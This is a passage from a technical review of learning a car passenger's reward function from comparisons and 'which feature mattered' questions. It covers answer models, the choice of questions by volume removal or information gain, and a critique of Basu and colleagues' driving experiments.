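Multiplying the two probabilities assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know a person's weights, their choice of drive doesn't help predict which feature they will name. Basu and colleagues describe this as a design choice. Its advantage is that someone who picks the wrong drive by mistake can still tell the learner which feature matters.

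The assumption also lets people explain a choice with a feature that counted against it. Suppose drive B is one unit faster, while drive A is one unit better on both clearance and lane position. A passenger with weights of 0.5 on speed, 0.4 on clearance and 0.3 on lane position prefers A by 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. Speed makes the largest single contribution, so the model's most likely answer is "speed", with probability 0.42. But she likes speed, so it would be strange for her to give it as her reason for choosing the slower drive.

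Basu and colleagues mention an alternative but don't develop it. The feature answer could depend on the choice, so that people name only features that favour the drive they chose. One way to write this is

$$P(f \mid c, \theta, q) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\beta^f |\theta_f \Delta_f|} & \text{if feature } f \text{ favours } c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The passenger who chose A would then say "clearance" with probability 0.56 and "lane position" with probability 0.44, and would never say "speed".

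The models can lead to quite different beliefs. Suppose A is one unit faster, B keeps one unit more clearance, and the person answers "A" and "clearance". The learner starts with Nora, Tom and Ines equally likely, where Ines is a passenger who enjoys tight gaps.

| Candidate | True preference | Belief if the answers are independent | Belief if the reason must favour the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
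| Nora (0.9, 0.1, 0) | A by 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Tom (0.1, 0.9, 0) | B by 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Ines (0.1, −0.9, 0) | A by 1.0 | 0.64 | 1 |

Under the alternative, the person must have chosen A because it keeps less clearance, and only Ines would do that. If we assume independence, Tom could have chosen the wrong drive by mistake and then correctly named what he cares about.

If it really was Tom, the alternative has made an error that later answers can't correct, because a probability of zero stays at zero. A learner using this model would need to give a small probability to reasons that don't fit. How large it should be depends on how people understand the question. Basu and colleagues ask which feature is "most responsible for the difference in your preference", and a careful person might take this to include a feature that nearly changed their mind.

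The two answers are also not independent if the same lapse affects both. Suppose Tom doesn't notice the difference in clearance in this pair. He picks A because it is faster, and when the learner asks why, he says "speed". A learner choosing between Nora and Tom would assign Nora a probability of 0.69 after the choice alone and 0.94 after both answers. The learner would be counting the explanation as new evidence, although it resulted from the same oversight as the choice.

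The comparison model of Merker and colleagues can represent an oversight like this. They replace the single coefficient with one per feature:

$$P(\text{“A”} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \Phi_i(A)}}{e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \Phi_i(A)} + e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \Phi_i(B)}}.$$

If all the coefficients are equal, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Setting one to zero removes that feature, as if the person had chosen without seeing it. If the learner set the coefficient for clearance to zero and kept the others at 1, Tom's choice of A would raise its belief in Nora only to 0.58. But doing so requires knowing that Tom had overlooked clearance. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot sets the coefficients before it asks, based on which features it assumes the person will consider.

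### Reward-rational choice

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a general recipe for answer models, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, and it requires a grounding function that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}},$$

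where $r$ is the reward function and $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. When an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories, and each stands for itself. Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the options are "off" and "do nothing". "Off" stands for what the robot had done up to that moment followed by staying still, and "do nothing" stands for the rest of its planned trajectory. The learner can treat switching off as a comparison in which the person preferred the robot to stop. The instruction "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely. In the same way, each setting of the sliders used by Mindermann and colleagues stands for the behaviour it produces.

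Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind. The rich query uses the same kind of product and relies on the same independence assumption.

Importance queries are not among the kinds of feedback that they list, and it isn't obvious how to include them. The word "speed" doesn't stand for a behaviour, so it has no reward. We could supply a grounding by imagining that the rejected drive changes in one respect. If Nora chooses A, "speed" could stand for drive B with its speed changed to match A's. The reward of this altered drive is

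$$R(B) + \theta_f\,\big(\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)\big).$$

$R(B)$ is the same for every feature, so it cancels out of the softmax, leaving only the feature's signed contribution in favour of the chosen drive. In this version, the person names the single change that would most improve the drive they rejected.

This gives sensible results in the difficult cases above. The passenger who dislikes speed chooses the slower drive and says "speed" with probability 0.92, because slowing the other drive would improve it most. If Tom picks the faster drive by mistake, he says "clearance" with probability 0.04, compared with 0.81 under independence and zero under the strict alternative. An odd answer therefore counts heavily against a candidate but doesn't eliminate it. The altered drive may be physically impossible, but the learner needs only its feature values to calculate the reward.

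Basu and colleagues' model differs in that it applies the same softmax to the size of a contribution, which isn't the reward of any behaviour. It assumes that people are trying to give an accurate explanation. Someone whose choices reliably follow their reward may still give inaccurate explanations, so a high $\beta^c$ is no reason to assume a high $\beta^f$.

### From random answers to error-free ones

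The two coefficients have the following effects at their limits.

| Coefficient | At zero | At infinity |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta^c$, for the comparison | Choices are random and teach nothing. | Choices are error-free, and each eliminates all weights under which the other drive is better. |
| $\beta^f$, for the importance query | The person names each of the $F$ features with probability $1/F$. The rich query teaches no more than the comparison. | The person always names the largest contribution. The answer eliminates all weights under which another feature contributes more. |

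Jeon and colleagues also allow negative values. At minus infinity, the person always picks the worst option. If the learner knows this, those choices are as informative as always picking the best option.

The learner has to assume a value for $\beta^f$, and a wrong value can distort its estimate of the reward. If Nora correctly says "speed", the learner's belief in her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.69 when it assumes $\beta^f = 1$, and to 0.98 when it assumes 5. If she says "clearance" by mistake, the belief falls to 0.31 or 0.02, respectively. If her real coefficient is 1, she will say "clearance" 24% of the time, and a learner that starts from an even belief and assumes 5 will nearly rule out her reward each time it hears that answer.

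Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this problem for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In simulated grid worlds, assuming too high a $\beta$ did more harm than assuming too low a $\beta$. They prove that the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. They didn't test importance queries, but the proof needs only the softmax form, so it also applies to those queries. They advise measuring $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback and guessing low if that isn't possible.

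To measure $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward function and asked for feedback according to that reward instead of their own wishes. The learner could then calculate how often the answers were wrong. With 20 such answers across four reward functions, a simulated learner performed about as well as one that knew the true $\beta$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), $\beta$ cannot be identified without a known reward of this kind. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that in practice one could also fit $\beta$ by averaging over the possible rewards.

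This kind of calibration may not work well for importance queries. If an experimenter tells Nora to pretend that clearance is worth twice as much as speed and then asks which feature matters most in a pair, she can calculate the answer. Her answers would show how well she multiplies and compares, but $\beta^f$ should measure how well she can identify her own reasons. The resulting $\beta^f$ would probably be too high. A single coefficient also models mistakes as random, but people may consistently name the wrong feature.

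Guessing too low a value for $\beta$ can also distort the estimated reward, even when the person makes no mistakes. The softmax gives an answer a higher probability when the winning option wins by more, so a learner that expects mistakes will interpret consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a low guess is safe in this case because the true reward remains one of the best explanations of the answers whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes, but this need not be true.

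For example, a passenger with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) likes speed somewhat more than clearance and always correctly names the feature with the largest contribution. Over ten pairs that differ by one unit on each of these two features, she says "speed" every time. A learner that assumes $\beta^f = 2.5$ would expect that answer 55% of the time from her and 81% of the time from Nora. If it started with the two equally likely, it would end up assigning a probability of 0.98 to Nora's weights. With $\beta^f$ at infinity, it would correctly keep them equally likely, because Nora would have given the same ten answers. A pair that differs twice as much in clearance as in speed would distinguish them, since the first passenger would say "clearance" and Nora would still say "speed".

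## Choosing the next question and letting people say "I don't know"

To distinguish Nora from the passenger with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0), the learner needed two drives that differ twice as much in clearance as in speed. Active selection automates the search for such pairs. For each question in a pool, the learner predicts the answers from its current belief and scores the question by how much it expects to learn. It asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief, and repeats. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the methods below look only one question ahead.

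Basu and colleagues built a pool of 7,000 questions from 19 plausible driving rewards and 40 traffic situations. Every drive in the pool is the best under some reward, so choosing between two drives amounts to choosing between two rewards.

### Volume removal

In a Bayesian update, the candidates' probabilities sum to less than one until the learner rescales them. Volume removal measures the shortfall. For an answer $a$ to question $q$ it is

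$$V(q, a) = 1 - p_a, \qquad p_a = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta, q),$$

where $p_a$ is also the probability that the learner predicts for that answer. For a rich query, Basu and colleagues average the volume removed over every possible pair of answers, such as "A" and "speed", which simplifies to

$$\sum_a p_a\,(1 - p_a) = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2.$$

This is one minus the sum of the squared predictions, so it is largest when all answers are equally likely. That makes sense for error-free comparisons, because if half the candidates would say "A" and half "B", either answer eliminates half of them. But the sum also shrinks when every candidate gives the answer the same low probability, and then rescaling restores exactly the belief the learner started with.

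Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a comparison between identical trajectories achieves the maximum. Neither they nor Basu and colleagues extend the proof to rich queries, but the extension is short. If the two drives are identical, every candidate picks A with probability 1/2 and names each of the seven features with probability 1/7. All 14 pairs of answers then have probability 1/14, and the score is

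$$1 - 14 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{14}\right)^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{14} \approx 0.93.$$

No question with 14 possible answers can score higher, and the learner gains nothing from this one.

A good question can at least tie with the useless one in a plain comparison, but it can lose in a rich query, as the following table shows. The learner thinks Nora and Tom are equally likely. With three features, there are six possible pairs of answers, and the coefficients are still $\beta^c = 1$ and $\beta^f = 2.5$.

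| How drive A differs from drive B | Volume removal | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.83 | 0 bits |
| 1 unit faster, 1 unit more clearance | 0.74 | 0.43 bits |
| 1 unit faster, 1 unit less clearance | 0.77 | 0.48 bits |
| 3 units faster, 3 units less clearance | 0.58 | 0.98 bits |

The last question has the lowest volume-removal score, even though its answer would almost settle whether the passenger is Nora or Tom. Nora would nearly always answer "A" and "speed", and Tom would nearly always answer "B" and "clearance", so only two of the six possible answer pairs are likely, whereas random answers would make all six likely.

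Basu and colleagues had some protection from this because their learner could choose only from a fixed pool of drives, each optimal for some reward. For comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice because the search usually stops at a local maximum before reaching the global one.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the weights:

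$$\max_q \;\; H(a \mid q) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(a \mid \theta, q)\big].$$

This favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict (a high first term) but the person can give confidently (a low second term). For two identical drives and seven features, both terms equal $\log_2 14$, or 3.8 bits, so the difference is zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so the question that maximised volume removal now has the lowest possible score. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) proves the same for comparisons under a reward that need not be linear. Basu and colleagues mention information gain as an alternative but didn't use it.

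In practice the learner draws $M$ sets of weights from its belief and computes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_a \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid \theta, q)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(a \mid \theta, q)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta', q)}.$$

This takes about as much computation as volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues show that, with a finite pool of questions and no sampling error, looking only one question ahead is guaranteed to gain at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it asks about three times as many questions.

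Volume removal also leads to questions that people find hard to answer. If a robot assigns equal probability to every preferred speed from 0 to 10 m/s, it might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better. The answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the two speeds are too close for people to tell apart easily.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria on simulated users in four tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. Information gain led to faster learning in all four, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. They also asked 15 people about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions easier in every task. They said they couldn't tell the options apart more often with volume removal, and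 the difference was significant in the two simulated tasks. In those tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

All of these questions were comparisons. Before asking them, Bıyık and colleagues asked everyone to rank the features, to encourage consistent choices. The robot didn't learn from the rankings, but the exercise may have made both groups of questions easier to answer.

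### Building a scene in which the features come apart

A selection rule can only pick from the pairs available. On an empty road, no pair of drives will show whether a passenger would accept less distance from other cars in order to overtake.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the learner change the scene as well as the trajectories. For a given scene, the method works as follows:

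1. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief and keep a few that point in very different directions.
2. For each set, compute the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
3. Score every pair of these trajectories by information gain and keep the best pair.

An outer search then varies the scene, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing a road from grass to gravel, and looks for the scene whose best pair scores highest. If Nora and Tom are the remaining candidates, we expect this search to find a road with a car to overtake, because their best drives differ there.

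Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between true and learned rewards for ten simulated users. It reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for planning a delivery route. Removing either the scene design or the sampling of different weights made learning slower or less accurate.

They also ran a study with 25 people, who answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The median correlations were:

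| Method | Table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random scenes, chosen by information gain | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the behaviour that currently looks best | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods on the table task was not statistically significant. People rated the ease of choosing at a median of 6 out of 7 with CRED, compared with 4.5 and 5 with the other methods, and reported less mental effort with CRED. The random method had done well in the simulated delivery task, partly because its trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, but real people found those trajectories harder to interpret.

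Tung and colleagues told the participants what to prefer, for example to keep the coffee away from electronics. That gave them a true reward to measure against, but people who are working out their own wishes may find the same comparisons harder. They also list the slow nested search as a limitation. CRED uses only comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much an importance query would add once the scene is well chosen, though it would probably add less.

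### Pairs that differ on few features

Basu and colleagues found in a pilot study that their rich-query learner tended to choose drives that differed only slightly overall and on very few features. They say this makes the feature answer more useful. It also makes both the comparison and the feature question easier to answer. If two drives differ only in speed and clearance, a passenger has one trade-off to consider and two plausible reasons for her choice instead of seven.

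But the small overall differences could also arise because volume removal is highest for identical drives. A learner that maximises it over a fixed pool would therefore tend to choose nearly identical pairs.

This also affects how we should interpret the pilot's most surprising result. Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta^c$, the reliability of people's comparisons, at 1.6 for comparison-only questions and 5.65 for rich queries, and concluded that people compared more accurately when they also had to name a feature. They suggest that the easier pairs might explain the improvement. But the model always multiplies $\beta^c$ by the difference in reward between the two drives. If the drives in the rich queries were 3.5 times closer in reward, people who chose the better drive equally often in both conditions would still produce these estimates. The share of correct choices would have been a better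 measure of accuracy.

Bıyık and colleagues also tried favouring simple pairs. They subtracted a penalty from the information gain, and the penalty was smaller when the gap between the largest and second-largest feature differences was wider, since a pair that differs mainly in one feature may be easier to interpret. Merker and colleagues use information gain to direct comparisons towards features that earlier data left unresolved.

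For rich queries, this can go too far. If two drives differ only in speed, anyone who sees a difference will name speed, so the learner should learn nothing from the answer. But the answer model doesn't account for this. With a difference of one unit, it predicts that Nora says "speed" 83% of the time and Tom 39%. The learner therefore expects 0.15 bits of information from the importance query, and when Tom gives the only sensible answer, its probability that he is Nora rises from 0.5 to 0.68. This is another reason to offer people only the features that differ.

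### "I don't know"

A passenger may be able to choose between two drives without being able to say why. Basu and colleagues therefore tried letting people skip the importance query, in which case the learner updates on the comparison alone. Their model assumes that a person skips when all the features are about equally likely answers:

$$P(\text{skip} \mid \theta, q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|P(f \mid \theta, q) - \tfrac{1}{F}\big| \le \epsilon \text{ for every feature } f, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

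They set the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.066, based on a pilot. With seven features, the person skips only if every feature has a probability between 0.077 and 0.209. This condition is narrow at $\beta^f = 2.5$. She answers if speed contributes more than about 0.18 to the preference and nothing else contributes. She also answers if speed and clearance contribute 0.5 each, because the model gives each a probability of 0.29, although "I don't know" would be a natural reply from someone torn between two strong reasons. In this model, the people who skip are mostly those who see hardly any difference that matters to them.

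Basu and colleagues simulated three versions 100 times each, all with the same true reward. The learner's belief after 40 questions is shown below. Weights count as "close" if their dot product with the true weights exceeds 0.9.

| Version | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of close weights |
|---|---|---|
| People must always name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| People may skip, and the learner ignores this when choosing questions | 0.016 | 0.8 |
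| People may skip, and the learner allows for this when choosing questions | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The paper gives the 0.8 as 0.9 in a second place, without explaining the discrepancy.

Skipping helped, as Basu and colleagues expected, but this result is odd. If the answer model is right, even a very noisy answer can't, on average, lower the probability of the true weights, because the learner already discounts it for noise. For a fixed list of questions, discarding answers should therefore never help on average. Skipping may have led the learner to better questions later, the simulated users may not quite have matched the model, or 100 runs for one reward may be too few to average out the noise. The case for skipping is stronger with real people, because someone who has to give a reason may invent one, and the learner doesn't model that.

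The third version was the surprise for Basu and colleagues. It changes only the choice of questions, so that the learner avoids importance queries it expects people to skip:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[P(\text{skip} \mid \theta, q)\sum_c P(c \mid \theta, q)\,V^{\text{skip}}(q,c) + \big(1 - P(\text{skip} \mid \theta, q)\big)\sum_a P(a \mid \theta, q)\,V(q,a)\Big].$$

$V^{\text{skip}}$ is the volume removed by the comparison alone. The results were about as bad as with no importance queries. Basu and colleagues conjecture that volume removal interacts badly with the skipping model, but they don't report testing this, for example by running it with information gain.

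The identical-options problem can't be the whole reason the new rule did worse than the original. Everyone would skip the importance query for two identical drives, so the new rule scores that question only 0.5 instead of 0.93. A question about drives just different enough that people don't skip can still score close to 0.93, even though people's answers about features are nearly random. That is a bad incentive, but the original rule had it too.

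Another approach is to treat "I don't know" as an answer with its own probability, so that the learner can update on it. If a passenger sees that one drive is much faster and still can't name a feature that mattered, her weight on speed is probably small. Bıyık and colleagues did something similar for comparisons by adding an "About Equal" option, with

$$P(\text{“A”}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{“About Equal”}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(\text{“A”})\,P(\text{“B”}).$$

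The parameter $\delta$ represents the smallest difference that people notice. At the paper's setting of $\delta = 1$, a person chooses "About Equal" 46% of the time when the options are equally good and 38% of the time when one is better by 1.0. In simulations, offering "About Equal" reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Learning from the "About Equal" answers worked better than discarding them in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

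### Is the second question worth the time?

So far the learner asks for a reason after every comparison. It could instead wait for the person's choice and then decide whether to ask why.

The information in a rich query splits into two parts, the information from the choice $c$ and whatever the feature $f$ adds once the learner knows the choice:

$$I(\theta; c, f) = I(\theta; c) + I(\theta; f \mid c).$$

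When A is one unit faster and has one unit less clearance, the choice gives 0.11 bits at $\beta^c = 1$ and the reason adds 0.38. If watching and comparing the drives takes 23 seconds and naming a feature takes 7, the importance query yields more than ten times as much information per second as the comparison. At $\beta^c = 5$, the choice alone gives 0.87 bits and the reason adds only about 0.04. Asking why is useful at $\beta^c = 1$ because the choice is unreliable, and a learner that gets reliable choices on well-designed pairs gains much less from asking.

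Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking a question from its expected information, and choose the question with the highest net value. They prove that the learner should stop when even the best question has a negative net value, because under their assumptions later questions can't be worth more. To set the penalty, someone still has to decide how many bits a second of the person's time is worth. Waiting time matters too. In a robot study in Bıyık's thesis, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained. Another participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons, and wanted the robot to indicate, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better.

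A robot can use the same principle to choose between types of question. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain. In their grid worlds, learning from demonstrations was fast at first but soon levelled off, and comparisons led to more learning in the end. *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, also lets a robot choose both the question and the type of interaction, using costs that the designer can set.

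Researchers disagree on whether the best type of question changes as learning goes on. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses response times from people recruited online to compare asking people to rank a set of items with asking them to select from a set. The ratio of information between question types stayed roughly constant, which would let a designer pick the best type once and keep it. *QUIVER* (2026), which chooses questions by their value per unit of cost, suggests saving costlier, more informative questions for late in training, when the learner has to distinguish between options that are all good. The Nora and Tom example suggests that the ratio would not stay constant for importance queries, because the value of a reason depends so much on what the choice has already settled.

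*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds the probability that the person will respond in the requested format. A learner could estimate this probability from how often each person has said "I don't know", and ask people who rarely have an answer fewer importance queries.

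## Experiments on driving preferences

Basu and colleagues expected rich queries to produce a more accurate reward than the same number of plain comparisons. They tested this on simulated passengers, whose true weights they knew, and then on ten real people. Both groups judged drives in a simulator that shows the road from above, with one other car following a fixed path.

The learner chose its questions from the pool of 7,000 described earlier. The pool probably contains nearly every possible pairing, since 19 rewards form 171 pairs, which make 6,840 questions across 40 traffic situations. The road-edge feature, one of the seven, had a flaw that Basu acknowledges in the dissertation and corrects in later experiments. It depended only on the distance to the edge, so if a passenger wanted to stay away from the edge, a car that had already left the road would score better by driving further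 off. Both methods used the same feature, so the flaw shouldn't favour either.

### Passengers who make no mistakes

In the first simulation, passengers answered both questions without error, and the learner knew this. Basu and colleagues repeated the experiment for 20 sets of true weights and measured accuracy in four ways:

- the probability that the learner assigns to the true weights
- the total probability of all weights close to the true ones (a dot product above 0.9)
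- the dot product between the true weights and the learner's best guess, which shows how nearly the two point in the same direction
- regret (the true reward lost) when the car drives by the best guess in new traffic situations

Rich queries did better on all four. The F statistic in the table compares the difference between the methods with the leftover variation, and would be around 1 if the methods were equally good. The last column gives the share of the remaining variation that the type of question explains, calculated as F / (F + 778).

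| Measure | F(1, 778) | p | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights | 374.02 | < .0001 | 32% |
| Total probability of close weights | 33.60 | < .0001 | 4% |
| Dot product with the best guess | 4.89 | .02 | 0.6% |
| Regret | 10.14 | < .01 | 1.3% |

The type of question greatly affects how confident the learner is in exactly the right weights, but it has much less effect on the learner's best guess and on how the car would drive. Regret is the most relevant measure because a passenger only experiences the driving, and the advantage in regret is modest.

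The p-values are probably too small. The simulation has 20 true rewards and two methods, and its plots cover 20 questions. That makes 800 data points, which fits the 778 degrees of freedom. The test therefore seems to treat the learner's belief after each question as an independent observation, although each belief is mostly the same as the previous one. Only the 20 true rewards are independent. The result for the probability of the true weights would very likely remain significant under a stricter test, but the result for the dot product might not.

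### The pilot and the noisy simulations

To decide how many mistakes to simulate, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with "a few real users". They estimated each person's true weights, asked the person questions in different traffic situations, and searched several thousand values for the rationality coefficients that best fitted the answers. Their estimates of $\beta^c$ were 1.6 when people only compared two drives and 5.65 when they also named a feature. For drives that differ by 1.0 in reward, these estimates mean that people pick the better one 83% of the time in the first case and 99.6% of the time in the second.

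These estimates depend on the estimated weights and on how far apart the drives were. If a person's weights are wrong, some of their correct choices look like mistakes, which lowers the coefficient. But participants felt that they compared drives better when they also had to name a feature, and rated that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average.

For the noisy simulations, Basu and colleagues ran each of the 20 true rewards 100 times with each method, for up to 40 questions. They set $\beta^f$ to 2.5, which implies more mistakes than the pilot's estimate of 3.8, and gave the learner the correct coefficients. Rich queries again did better on all four measures, with F(1, 100,000) above 335 and p < .0001 for each. With so many data points, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. At an F of 335, the query type explains about 0.3% of the variation not explained by other factors. The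 paper reports only this lower limit on F, so the effects could be larger. In the plots, the probability of the true weights reaches at most 0.018 after 40 questions, so the learner still assigned most of the probability to other weights.

It isn't clear which values of $\beta^c$ these simulations used. According to the text, the values follow the pilot, with a separate one for each method. But the caption of one plot gives 5 for comparison-only queries and 2 for rich queries, roughly the reverse of the pilot's estimates. The dissertation repeats this caption.

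If the caption has swapped the labels, the simulated passengers compared drives more reliably when they answered rich queries. For two drives that differ by 1.0, with either equally likely to be the better one, a comparison yields 0.94 bits at $\beta^c = 5$ and 0.47 bits at $\beta^c = 2$. The rich-query learner would then have got about twice as much information from each comparison, even without the feature answers. If the caption is right, rich queries did better despite less reliable comparisons, which would be much stronger evidence for them. A swapped label seems more likely, given the text.

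Another simulation avoided this problem by keeping all comparisons error-free. The learner still assumed $\beta^f = 2.5$, while the simulated passengers' actual coefficient ranged from 0.01 (almost random reasons) to 30 (almost error-free reasons). Accuracy rose with the coefficient, from about the level of comparison-only learning to about the level of error-free rich queries. Since only the reliability of the reasons varied, the improvement must come from them. This is the paper's clearest evidence that reasons provide useful information, as long as people produce them in the way the model assumes.

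Basu and colleagues seem too optimistic in also taking this simulation as a sign that guessing $\beta^f$ wrong does little damage, because the error-free comparisons protected the learner. Each comparison permanently eliminates some wrong weights, and no number of misleading reasons can bring them back.

When comparisons are noisy, random reasons could make the learner worse than if it had never asked for them. Suppose the learner considers two sets of weights equally likely: Nora's true weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which weigh speed and clearance equally. It asks nine importance queries about pairs that differ by one unit on both features. Nora answers at random, naming each of the three features three times. A learner that assumes $\beta^f = 2.5$ would lower the probability of Nora's true weights from 0.5 to 0.03, because it would treat the evenly spread answers as evidence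 that no feature stands out.

### Ten real passengers

Ten undergraduate and graduate students, each with at least a year's driving experience, took part in the user study. They each answered 20 comparison-only queries and 20 rich queries, and could skip the feature part of a rich query. This gave two learned reward functions per person, one from each method.

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Basu and colleagues had participants judge the driving instead. In each of ten new traffic situations, a participant saw the best drive under each learned reward, chose between them and rated both. Participants chose the drive from rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on all four statements:

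| Statement about the drive | F(1, 175) | p |
|---|---|---|
| It matches what I want the car to do | 11.52 | < .001 |
| It is what I would expect the car to do | 10.00 | < .01 |
| I would like to ride in the car | 14.41 | < .001 |
| It is the right combination of safety and efficiency | 15.05 | < .001 |

The 74% preference for rich queries comes from ten people each choosing in ten situations. If those 100 choices were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. But each person compared the same two learned rewards all ten times, so someone for whom rich queries happened to produce a good reward would prefer it repeatedly. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would grow to about 17 points. Rich queries would still be ahead, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 91%. The tests on the ratings have the same weakness,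 because ten people can give 175 degrees of freedom only if each rating is treated as independent.

Participants also liked the questions. They rated three statements about answering them on a scale from 1 to 7: that it was useful (5.8), that it made the car's workings more transparent (5.9), and that it helped them compare the drives (6.3). They found the robot that asked for reasons more intelligent, effective and trustworthy.

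The evidence on effort is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues report that everyone was willing to answer feature queries to help the car learn, "even if it was extra work", and cite the rating of the fifth statement in their questionnaire. But that statement is "I liked when I did not have to answer feature queries", so agreeing with it would suggest the opposite. They also report an average of 6.0 across all the statements about the experience, including one that the method was annoying. An average that high reflects a good experience only if they reversed the scores of the negative statements, which they don't mention doing.

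Participants necessarily knew which robot had asked them for reasons, and a robot that asks why may seem more intelligent whether or not it learns more. Their choices between drives are less likely to be biased by this if they couldn't tell which method produced each drive. The paper doesn't report whether they could, or whether half of them answered the rich queries first. Order matters because people said the feature queries helped them understand the car. Those who answered them first might also have made better comparisons in the comparison-only part, which would shrink the measured advantage.

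### Reasons or easier pairs

Each learner chose its own pairs, so the two methods differed in more than the question about features. The rich-query learner's pairs differed on few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

Bıyık and colleagues found, in an experiment that used comparisons without asking for reasons, that easier pairs can improve the learned reward. Basu and colleagues used volume removal, the rule that did worse in that experiment, for both of their methods, so their comparison-only learner was weaker than it needed to be.

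Research on surveys is consistent with this. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* is the protocol for a survey in which patients choose between two treatments described by 4 of 14 attributes. The survey deliberately gives some attributes the same value in both treatments, and the protocol cites earlier research finding that such overlap makes choices more consistent and reduces dropout.

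Overlap may also change how people choose. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* reports an experiment that varied whether options could tie on some attributes. When ties were possible, fewer people chose by their most important attribute alone and more weighed all the attributes, although using one attribute remained the most common strategy. The learner's linear reward better describes people who weigh all the attributes. If the same happens with drives, pairs that differ on few features would raise the fitted $\beta^c$ even if people chose no more carefully.

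The pilot's numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose drive A is one unit faster than drive B but keeps one unit less clearance, and the learner assigns Nora and Tom equal probability. At $\beta^c = 1.6$, the choice alone yields 0.24 bits. At $\beta^c = 5.65$, it yields 0.91 bits, and adding the reason (with $\beta^f = 2.5$) raises the total only to 0.94. On this pair, about 97% of the advantage of rich queries would come from the more reliable choice and 3% from the reason. If the choices were more reliable because the pairs were easier, a comparison-only learner could get nearly the whole benefit by showing the same pairs.

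There is another possibility, which is that having to give a reason makes people look more carefully. In that case the question is worth asking even if the learner ignores the answer. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to vary the pairs and the question independently:

| | People only compare | People compare and name a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen for comparison-only learning | Tested by Basu and colleagues | Not tested |
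| Pairs chosen for rich queries | Not tested | Tested by Basu and colleagues |

A control group could compare the pairs chosen for rich queries without giving reasons. If the learner does as well with their answers as with those of people who also give reasons, the pairs explain the gain. If it does worse, the experimenter can delete the reasons from the other group's answers and learn the reward again from the choices alone. Any resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the reasons contributed. If the learned reward is still better than the control group's, being asked for reasons improved people's choices.

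For this comparison to work, the pairs would have to be fixed in advance or copied from one participant to another. Otherwise a learner that receives reasons will use them to pick its next pair, and the two groups will soon be answering different questions. Basu and colleagues could delete the reasons from the answers they already have. This wouldn't separate the effect of easier pairs from that of participants looking more carefully, but it would show how much the reasons contributed.

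A later study, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), removes the difference in pairs by drawing them at random for every type of question. Questions about features still led to a more accurate reward, so easier pairs are less likely to be the full explanation for the improvement. However, participants judged mushrooms using a reward function the experimenters gave them, so they could calculate which features mattered rather than identify their own reasons.

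### Equal questions, unequal time

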